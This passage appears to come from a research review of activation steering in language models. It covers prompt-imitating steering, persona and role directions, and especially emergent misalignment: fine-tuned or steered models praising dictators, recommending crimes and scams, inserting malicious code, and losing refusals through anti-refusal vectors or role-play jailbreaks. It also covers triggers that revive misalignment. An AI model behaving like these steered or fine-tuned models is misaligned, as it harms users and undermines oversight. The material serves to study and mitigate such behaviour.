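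Steering's narrow lead over prompting on personality traits may not hold under other tests. Prompting did better than vectors on the personality tests in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025). *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that personality vectors reliably changed answers to multiple-choice and rating questions, but explicit personality cues in the prompt overrode the vectors.

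### Steering that imitates a prompt

Prompts also work by changing activations, so researchers can measure what a prompt changes and try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte took answers a model had written with a trait prompt, ran the model on the same text without that prompt, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The size of the change varied greatly between tokens. For sycophancy, the changes were larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering, and small at many other tokens.

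Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore varies the strength from token to token:

h' = h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine where to apply it. Like a rank-1 adapter, PSR combines a detector with a direction, but λ is never negative, so the detector cannot reverse the direction. The most successful version trains the detector and direction so that the steered activations match the prompted ones at the steered layer and every later layer.

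Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted answers, so that the comparison would be fair. The table gives the average trait score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at those strengths.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
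| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona vector scored 30.2 and the prompt scored 95.7. Bas and Novak had found the two methods about equal on misalignment behaviours in the same model, using the same kind of vector at almost the same layer. Heyman and Vandeputte used more effective prompts and did not let steering gain a higher trait score by sacrificing coherence. These two differences probably matter more than the wider range of behaviours Bas and Novak covered.

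If the unsteered models scored zero, the persona vector would recover a share of 0.32 in both Llama models and 0.49 in Qwen, while PSR at one layer would recover 0.73, 0.78 and 0.85. Higher starting scores would lower all of these shares. A single direction can therefore reproduce much more of a trait when its strength depends on the token. Steering matched the prompt only with a separate vector at every layer, and a constant strength then worked about as well as one that varied by token.

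Varying the strength mattered even more for formatting. Without steering or an instruction, Gemma 2 9B met 11.4% of the formatting requirements. A constant vector at one layer raised this only to 13.4%, while PSR at one layer reached 66.1% and an explicit instruction reached 85.7%. The researchers fixed α at 1 in this test, so a stronger constant vector might have done better. But a constant vector is poorly suited to requirements such as a title, which belongs only at the start. Some requirements also gave a number, such as three sections, which a vector for sections in general does not specify.

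This may help explain the mixed results for formatting. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), bullet points, a formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest styles to steer in both models tested. Rhyme, screenplays and third-person writing were among the hardest. A rhyme depends on an earlier line, so a model can't produce one just by making the same kind of word more likely throughout.

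### Different vectors with similar effects

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how far steered activations were from prompted ones. If a prompt changes an activation by p and steering changes it by s, the error is

error = |p − s| / |p|

Leaving the model unsteered gives an error of 1. Steering can get part of the change right and still have the same error. For example, if p = (3, 4) and s = (3, −1), then p − s = (0, 5) and the error is 5/5 = 1.

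For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted, so steering moved the activations further from the prompted ones. The error fell below 1 in later layers. Even with a constant vector, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern, so later layers partly corrected the effect of steering. PSR at every layer came much closer to the prompted activations. From layer 10 onwards, its error was smaller than the difference between two prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. These measurements used text written by the prompted model, so a steered model might not stay as close when writing its own answers.

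The two methods that acted at every layer both produced activations close to the prompted ones, but their vectors at a given layer had little in common. This is possible because each method can divide the change differently between layers. Suppose one method adds (2, 0) at one layer and (0, 2) at the next, while another adds (0, 2) first and then (2, 0). The two vectors are at right angles at each layer, but both methods have added (2, 2) after the second layer if nothing in between alters what they added.

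Different vectors at a single layer can also have the same effect on the output, because later layers may not respond to every part of them. Suppose later layers respond only to the first coordinate. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −0.5) are at right angles but have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version for changes small enough that the output responds approximately linearly. If later layers don't respond to at least one direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

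The experiments are less conclusive than the proof. The researchers built vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, by two methods. The two vectors for each trait had cosine similarities ranging from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed little. The vectors may have worked equally well, or neither may have had much effect. The researchers also added random vectors of length one to the steering vectors and saw little change, but this is a weak test if the steering vectors were much longer.

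### Taking on a role

One direction can control how fully a model takes on a role without determining which role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed vectors for 275 roles in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the average role vector from the average activation when the model answered as the Assistant, its default persona. This gave a direction from role-playing towards the Assistant.

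Models often keep their AI identity when a prompt gives them a job. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, was asked where it came from and replied that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering along the same direction when it was playing a debugger made it claim to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In both cases, the prompt supplied the job and the model invented a matching biography. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style whatever their role.

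Depending on the model, it took 4 to 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. No single direction can therefore distinguish all the roles, though each role could still have its own direction.

Lu and colleagues also used the Assistant direction to prevent harmful role-play. They changed an activation only when its component along this direction fell below a threshold, in which case they raised the component to the threshold. Doing this at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings partly by their scores on these tests, so performance could drop more on other tasks. Intervening only when needed may still reduce performance less than steering constantly.

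A convincing role also combines traits, and adding their vectors together often weakens at least one of them. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward every pair of 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 of the 171 pairs, one weakened substantially in 67, and both did in 40. They used the highest strength for both vectors, so some failures may have come from steering too strongly overall.

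### What single features contribute to a character

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the parts of a character in Gemma 3 4B. They compared the Assistant with four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with stories the model wrote. They selected 529 features across three layers, steered with each one and sorted them by effect. In one test, they prompted the model to play Lyra, an elven archivist. The table shows how steering with some of the features affected her.

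| Type of feature | Example | Effect on Lyra |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Childlike | She describes her "very, very long nose" in simple words |
| Concept | Body parts | She works in the archives of the "Upper Torse" |
| Assistant trait | Inviting questions | She repeatedly asks whether the user has questions |
| Assistant identity | Gemma as a language model | Her library spans "three vast models" |

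None of these features produced a whole character. The concept feature made the model bring up a subject even where it made no sense, much as the bridge feature did in Golden Gate Claude. Another feature affected how fully the model took on a role. When the model played Lyra, steering against this feature left her name and job unchanged but made her introduce herself as plainly as an assistant would.

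The roles also kept much of the Assistant's character. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the Assistant and from each of the four roles. Most features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost never active in stories. Poppy's character therefore seems to consist of many features, some of them shared with the Assistant.

The search may have missed features for whole characters. Danilov and colleagues generally required a feature to be active in at least 40% of samples. If they applied this threshold to all the role-play answers together, a feature active only in Poppy's answers could not have qualified, because she gave only a quarter of them. The answers were also only 50 tokens long, too short to test whether a character stays consistent. The toxic persona feature in the next section comes closer to controlling a whole character.

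Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. A sparse autoencoder may split one property among several features, and the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Adding a feature's direction avoids both problems, but it tests only whether the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour, not whether it is necessary.

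Random directions often had visible effects too. The researchers tried 150, and 86 changed the output consistently enough to pass the test used for features. Most of these changes did not fit a clear type, and none brought out the Assistant's traits or identity. But only 15 of the 529 selected features did so, and at a similar rate we would expect about three among the 86 random directions.

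## Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to coding. The effect largely disappeared when they kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure examples for teaching a security course. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky advice about finance and extreme sports.

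A model trained on bad medical advice can start recommending fraud, presumably because the training makes it rely more on something it already represents, such as a malicious or careless character. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can also learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. But general misalignment fits the training examples better and is less easily disturbed, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning produces it. If this general change is mostly movement along one direction, steering along that direction should be able to reproduce it.

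### How researchers score misaligned answers

Most researchers measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

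Small differences in scoring procedure change the measured rate of misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the insecure-code training on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model gave misaligned answers 6.6% of the time when they counted only coherent answers, 4.8% when they counted all answers, and 4.0% with their own scorer, which ignored answers written as code.

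The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions and the judge. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 prompts and a stricter judge, which did not count a wish for more power as misaligned unless it was malicious. The rates for a steered model and a fine-tuned model are therefore comparable only if both were measured with the same questions and the same judge.

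### A single direction in Qwen2.5-14B

Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. They had tested such a direction in 2025 in a version of Qwen2.5-14B they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. They computed a difference-in-means vector from misaligned and aligned answers at each of the model's 48 layers.

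They then steered the original chat model by adding one of these vectors at the layer it came from. Vectors from layers 12 to 31 made the model misaligned, and the most effective, near the middle of the network, produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time. Nadaf tested the original model on the same eight questions, and none of its 400 answers was misaligned. With a baseline of zero, the recovered share is 50 / 18.8, or about 2.7.

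Ablation also reduced misalignment. Another version of the model, fine-tuned on the same advice with nine rank-1 adapters, gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Ablating a single direction reduced this to 1%, and ablating a separate direction at each layer reduced it to zero. When the researchers ablated a direction from this model in another model, fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice, the second model's rate fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Most of the misbehaviour in both models depended on the same direction, even though they were fine-tuned on different subjects.

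The researchers also trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter, whose vector caused misalignment too. Its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04, so about 0.16% of its squared length lies along that direction. Yet removing that small component from the adapter reduced misalignment by 30%. The two vectors' effects on later layers were more similar than the vectors themselves, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.42. As with refusal, vectors that look almost unrelated may act through much of the same later processing.

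The examples used to build a vector affected the kind of misbehaviour it produced. When the researchers built a vector only from answers about gender, every misaligned answer was sexist. They could also steer towards narrower misbehaviour with vectors built from medical and financial answers. These topic vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, so each may combine general misalignment with a topic.

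### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues found a direction for misalignment in GPT-4o without building it from misaligned answers. Of the ten SAE entries that controlled misbehaviour most strongly, the most effective was one they named the toxic persona feature, which was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In both cases they kept incoherent answers within the 10% limit mentioned earlier.

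The increase in the feature's activity after fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security examples and listed the SAE entries that became more active. For each model, they picked 25 to 39 of these entries whose labels suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm and similar themes, then steered the original model with each one. The table compares the misalignment rate from steering with the most effective entry to the highest rate from fine-tuning. It uses the same 10% limit on incoherent answers for steering and an assumed baseline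 of zero.

| Model | Best single entry | Highest fine-tuned rate | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% | 1.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% | 0.61 |

The paper's summary gives lower maximum rates after fine-tuning for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), which would raise their ratios of steered to fine-tuned rates to 1.07 and 0.66. The steered rates are probably a little high in all four models, because the researchers chose the best entry and strength using the same eight questions they used to measure the rates.

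Only 25 of the 126 entries the researchers picked caused any misalignment, so a suggestive label was a poor guide to an entry's effect, though still much better than chance. When they steered three of the models with random entries from the same lists, each entry's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less.

### Weaker effects in larger Qwen models

A 2025 experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reproduced emergent misalignment less faithfully. The researchers trained single-layer adapters on insecure code and found that adapting one layer could be enough to cause emergent misalignment. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task, recorded how each adapter changed the activations, and averaged the most consistent changes into a vector.

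Steering the original model with these vectors produced answers much like those of the fine-tuned models. The steered model called women inferior, described totalitarian plans for ruling the world, and suggested scams and robberies as ways to make money. But to match the fine-tuned models' level of misalignment, the researchers had to multiply the vectors by large factors, from 20 at layer 41 to 150 at layer 21, which made the answers less coherent than the fine-tuned models' answers. They based this comparison on plots of the judge's scores and acknowledge that it is difficult to make rigorous.

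They conclude that one vector at one layer cannot fully capture emergent misalignment. The large factors suggest another possibility, that an adapter changes the activations much more on questions that invite misbehaviour than on an unrelated task. The average from the unrelated task would then mostly describe what the adapter does when its effect is small. The vectors from Qwen2.5-14B avoided this problem because the researchers built them from misaligned answers.

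Drake and Eberstadt built their direction from misaligned and aligned answers, but they set a harder test. They took the direction from a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code and used it to steer a second model that shared only its initial training with the first. On average over three training runs, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth run produced too few misaligned answers to build a direction from. The effect is small, but so was the effect of fine-tuning, which produced misaligned answers 3.41% of the time in the chat version of the model and 1.84% in the base version. The direction also raised the rate on 20 new questions to 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% without steering.

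The same direction failed in the original chat model, where none of 800 answers to the eight questions was misaligned. At the same length, a persona vector did steer this model, making 11.5% of its answers misaligned. The researchers built that vector from a trait description, using the automated method described earlier. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that their own direction contains components specific to the insecure-code model that do not produce misalignment in the original model, but they have not tested this. In Qwen2.5-14B, a direction from a fine-tuned model worked very well in the original. The difference may also come from the training data, since that direction came from a model fine-tuned on medical advice.

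Drake and Eberstadt also question whether different harmful datasets produce the same direction. They compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike, so they first rescaled the space to even out this variation. Rescaling lowered the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The other pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.27, whereas directions from repeated training runs on the same code had similarities between 0.75 and 0.84. By this measure, the directions share a component but are mostly different.

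### Removing the direction after training

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction is necessary on a version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because it had more misbehaviour to remove. Ablating the model's own direction in one group of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% without making the answers less coherent. Ablating it at every layer reduced misaligned answers to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Ablating a random direction made no difference.

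Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model also had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, ablating a direction from one fine-tuned model removed most of the misbehaviour in another. Both models had learned from bad advice written in ordinary prose, which may have made their misbehaviour more alike. Ablating the automated persona vector didn't reduce misalignment either. Adding it to other models had caused misalignment, so the vector is sufficient in some models but not necessary in this one.

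Vetter and colleagues found a similar mismatch. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably suppress it in the fine-tuned models. In Gemma 2, subtracting a different feature, active on megalomaniac declarations, reduced the rate to about 1% whichever subject the model had been fine-tuned on. Raising features that fine-tuning had weakened also worked. In Llama, adding the direction of a feature for the model's role as an assistant reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. Good behaviour can therefore be restored without reversing the feature that causes bad behaviour.

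### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the source of the misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model first wrote answers to neutral prompts. Nadaf then ran it on each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer's words were identical both times, so any difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main dimensions of this difference. These dimensions overlapped across subject areas 657 times as much as random ones would.

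Nadaf found a subspace of several dimensions at each of three layers, rather than a single direction. Adding it to the original model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, so the highest of these strengths produced about 1.6 times its rate. If Nadaf added the dimensions in fixed proportions, they summed to one vector at each layer, so the successful intervention may have needed only three vectors.

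Nadaf ablated the whole subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the resulting model gave no misaligned answers. Ablating a random subspace of the same size left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. But ablating the original subspace after the harmful training had finished removed only 36% of the misalignment. Either the finished model can express the misbehaviour in other ways, or ablation is less effective at that stage.

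Ablating the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training examples. Nadaf's score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any intervention that made all the model's answers more aligned would lower it. The ablation may also have removed the ability to play any bad character, not just a tendency to misbehave. Nadaf did not test that possibility or the model's general abilities, and all the results come from one model and one fine-tuning method.

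### Steering away from misalignment during training

Ablating a subspace during fine-tuning can prevent misalignment, but Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from a misalignment direction can increase it. They steered two Qwen2.5 models this way while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate in either model.

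The likely reason is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose that fitting the examples requires a component of 3 along the direction, and the researchers subtract 4. Training must then make the weights add 7, and when the steering stops, the component is 7 instead of 3. Ablation removes whatever the weights add along the direction, so compensating would not improve the fit.

The same reasoning weakens one of the researchers' arguments against a single direction. They also steered the 32-billion-parameter model towards misalignment while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code, and the misalignment rate was 0.50% with or without steering. They conclude that steering along one direction during training cannot install the behaviour. But steering already supplies the direction, so fine-tuning changes the weights less, which is why Runjin Chen and colleagues add persona vectors during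 training to prevent a trait.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that fine-tuning changes more than one direction. They took the weight changes from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only the largest components. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more components, rather than all at once with the first.

### Why a higher rate is not a better copy

Several of these steered models misbehave more often than the fine-tuned models, with recovered shares from about 1.3 to 2.7. The rate depends on the steering strength, which the researcher chooses, so a higher rate does not make a steered model a better copy. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao et al.) reports that harmful answers in one model rose from 0.32% at a strength of 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, when the text had become incoherent. When the rate varies this much with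 strength, some strength will usually match the fine-tuned rate whether or not the behaviour is the same.

For example, suppose a fine-tuned model misbehaves on 40% of questions about money and none about gender. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 20%. A steered model that misbehaves on half of both kinds has an overall rate of 50%, so its recovered share is 2.5. Reducing the steering strength until the model misbehaves on 20% of each kind brings the share to 1. But the steered model still misbehaves on gender questions that the fine-tuned model answers properly, and it misbehaves on money questions only half as often as the fine-tuned model does.

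The models in Nadaf's experiment may have differed in this way. The fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. At the steering strength that gave an overall rate of 45.4%, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions, by 36 percentage points on average. A fairer test would lower the steering strength until the two models' overall rates matched, then compare them question by question.

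Cao and colleagues argue that steering can cause more severe emergent misalignment than fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, then steered the original models with the average change in activations from fine-tuning, using separate vectors at several layers. They tested the models on two collections of directly harmful requests instead of the eight open-ended questions. On one collection, the steered Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of requests, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 20.5% and 0.6%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have comparable effects, so steering in general was not the cause. The exact figures seem fragile, since the paper gives both 23.3% and 12.8% for Qwen3.5-27B at the same steering strength.

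Cao and colleagues also report that the steered model answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. They treat this as a sign of greater severity, but it also means that the two models behave differently. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak because a model with it can still refuse directly harmful requests. The vectors may therefore have weakened refusal in addition to any misalignment they reproduced.

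### Whether the kinds of answer match

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the kinds of misbehaviour, using a broader set of prompts and measuring categories such as illegal recommendations, factual errors and absurd answers separately. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

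The fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Models trained on insecure code made fewer factual errors than those trained on bad advice, and more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy. Training on obviously wrong advice led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice led to fewer illegal recommendations. None of the fine-tuned models matched the pattern produced by steering any single feature. For example, GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona feature may recommend robbing a bank but remains as factually accurate as before, whereas a model trained on bad advice becomes less accurate.

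Each kind of training also made a different mixture of entries more active. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to increase the activity of entries for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice increased that of an entry for understatement. The entry that most strongly controlled absurd answers was more active in the models that gave more of them. This suggests that a fine-tuned model combines several features in proportions that depend on its training data. Steering with a matching mixture might reproduce the model's pattern of answers better than steering with any single entry, though the evidence linking entries to particular kinds of answer is mostly correlational.

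Open models show the same variety. In Gemma 2, the three most effective entries that Vetter and colleagues found each produced a different kind of answer to the same prompt: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Their most effective entry in Gemma 3, which reached 62%, made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that the plans were hypothetical. The fine-tuning examples, which gave subtly harmful advice, were very different in style.

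Vetter and colleagues also tried to make the features more active through training. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 effective entries, then fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 for each. The chosen entry became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often began to write like web pages instead of answering questions. For three entries, the researchers turned human-written documents into prompts and responses. The highest rate of misaligned answers after this change was 4.58%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Training on examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Making a misalignment feature more active therefore does not always make a model misbehave coherently.

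### Whether steering carries over the narrow skill

Fine-tuning on insecure code teaches a model to write insecure code as well as to misbehave more generally, so steering would have to produce both to reproduce the full behaviour. In a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice using nine rank-1 adapters, two adapters seemed to specialise in medical misbehaviour and six in general misbehaviour. Steering along a general misalignment direction would probably leave out much of what the two medical adapters do.

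Steering's effect on the narrow skill varies with the method. In the single-layer experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, some of the steered models' answers contained insecure code, so the vectors evidently encoded part of the skill. Cao and colleagues scored harmful answers from 0 to 100 for how much unrequested programming content they contained. On one collection of requests, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B scored 40.3 and the steered model 11.4. This score doesn't show whether the steered model would write insecure code when asked for a program, but it is further evidence that the two models write different kinds of harmful answer.

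The balance between general and narrow misbehaviour can also depend on steering strength. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained each steering vector for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on a single example. Each vector made the model insert one piece of malicious code into a web server, such as a command that deletes every file. The vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added another vector that suppressed refusal.

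The vectors also changed answers to unrelated questions. Dunefsky asked the model what it would do as ruler of the world while steering it with a vector for stealing a password file, and 27 of 100 answers contained "surveil". The word never appeared without steering or with the anti-refusal vector alone. But the four malicious-code vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, so training on one example does not identify a unique direction for misalignment.

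Dunefsky then varied the strength of one vector on the question about ruling the world. At moderate strengths, misaligned answers mentioned things like suppressing dissent. At high strengths, the answers were mostly about hacking or consisted of code. This trade-off does not arise in a fine-tuned model, which can write insecure code for a programming request and give a malicious answer to a question about politics.

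Fine-tuning can also produce either the general or the narrow effect with little of the other, which complicates the choice of reference condition. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code. As rank increased from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the share of answers containing insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. Full fine-tuning taught the chat model to write insecure code but left misaligned answers at 0.34%. If that model were the reference, a successful copy would write insecure code and show almost no general misalignment.

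### Whether it appears under the same conditions

Emergent misalignment can depend on the format of a conversation. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's runs, the model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when trained and tested with plain text, and 2.1% of the time with its normal chat format. Other models misbehave only in particular contexts. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common countermeasures seemed to remove emergent misalignment, but a contextual trigger could still bring it back.

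A steering vector could in principle reproduce this dependence on context, as the trigger vector for risky choices did in Gemma 3. But Wang, Engels and colleagues had trained that vector on examples with and without the trigger. Researchers build the misalignment vectors from averages over answers, SAE entries, or single examples of malicious code, and none of these methods teaches a model when to behave well. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model to misbehave only after a trigger phrase, building a vector from its misaligned answers, and checking whether the steered model still behaves well without the phrase.

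## Why one direction is enough for some behaviours and not others

In all six cases, steering a single direction could change what a model did, but it rarely reproduced everything the reference condition produced. The table gives one representative rate for each case, with the reference in brackets. The last three columns also draw on other experiments with the same behaviour.

| Case | Reference condition | Rate reached by steering | What was missing | Side effects | Effect of ablation |
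|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and languages | Prompt to reason in Chinese (70.5%) | 98.0% | For topics, mentions only where relevant | 13% of answers had no valid final choice | Small before the last layer |
| Refusal | The model's ordinary refusals | Up to 100% | Reasons that fit the request | Refusal of harmless requests | Ended most safety refusals, but 30–50% of most other kinds remained |
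| Sycophancy | Unsteered model only | 16.6 points more agreement with false claims | Praise | With some vectors, less agreement with true claims | Removed 27% of giving in to objections in one model, with no clear effect in two |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step prompt (79.3% correct) | 73.3% | Over half of the prompt's gain on a logic task | Working about a third as long | Suppressing 25 features lowered accuracy below the direct prompt's |
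| Traits and roles | Trait prompt (score of 95.7) | 30.2 | Details of particular roles | Less relevant and coherent answers | Rare for single features |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice (18.8%) | Up to 50% | Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as factual errors | Incoherent text at high strengths | Cut the rate from 11.25% to 1% in one model |

The rates come from different models and tests, so each can be compared only with its own reference. Two exceed their reference, but both have gaps in other columns. A high rate also does not mean that ablation has a large effect. For example, adding the language direction switches the language almost completely, but ablating it makes little difference in most layers.

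At least six explanations are plausible, and several may apply to the same behaviour.

### Starting a routine the model already has

Steering worked well where training had already taught the model a routine that needed only a signal to begin. One example is the disclaimer "I'm just an AI", which Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied in eight open chat models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its usual signal is the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. The models disclaimed more and used phrases such as "I feel" less with the template than without it.

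In three of the models, Maczan found a direction that controlled these disclaimers. Adding it to a model running without the template made the model give disclaimers as if the template were there, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Disclaimers are easy to reproduce because they are much the same in every conversation, so it matters little if steering makes the model's responses less varied.

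Two experiments from the reasoning case test this explanation. In the first, the same backtracking vector worked in a model trained to reason but failed in its base model, so the vector depended on a routine that the training had built. In the second, vectors added at random positions helped a base model much less than well-timed ones, so timing also mattered.

The evidence about knowledge is weaker. Steering brought out little of what Llama knew about Marie Curie, but prompting showed that Llama had the knowledge, so the experiment did not test whether a vector can supply facts a model has never learned. A vector can at least select a known fact, as when one made Gemma 3 12B treat a codename as a particular city. Supplying a new fact is probably harder. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many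 neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact seems to consist of many pieces. This finding is consistent with the idea that one direction cannot supply knowledge, but does not test that idea.

### One name for several behaviours

A word such as "sycophancy" can cover behaviours with separate causes, so steering along one direction may produce only some of them. The sycophancy experiments support this, since steering with a vector for agreeing with false claims hardly changed how much the model praised. Similarly, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors.

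In four open models, reported risk-taking and actual risk-taking also depended on largely separate directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered the models while they either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a task that involved taking risks. They used the same vector at the same strength in both situations, and compared nine ways of building it from task instructions, the model's own decisions in the task, or descriptions of risk-taking or general personality. A researcher who measured only the questionnaire answers could conclude that a vector controls risk-taking when it mainly controls how the model describes itself.

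A single vector can change two behaviours that have separate directions, because the sum of two vectors is also a vector. Suppose that adding (1, 0) makes a model take more risks and adding (0, 1) makes it describe itself as bolder. Adding (1, 1) does both. But the vector fixes the proportion between them, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a prompt that makes the model bold in one situation and modest in another. Researchers could separate almost any behaviour into parts, but this matters only when the reference condition changes those parts in proportions that vary between situations.

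### A constant push in a changing context

A constant vector pushes equally hard at every token and on every prompt. For one strength to work on all prompts, it must be high enough to trigger the behaviour on the prompt that needs the most and low enough to keep the text intact on the most fragile prompt. If prompt i needs a strength of at least tᵢ and its answer collapses at cᵢ, a constant strength a must satisfy

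largest tᵢ ≤ a < smallest cᵢ

A strength that adapts to the prompt only needs tᵢ < cᵢ for each prompt separately, which is much easier to satisfy.

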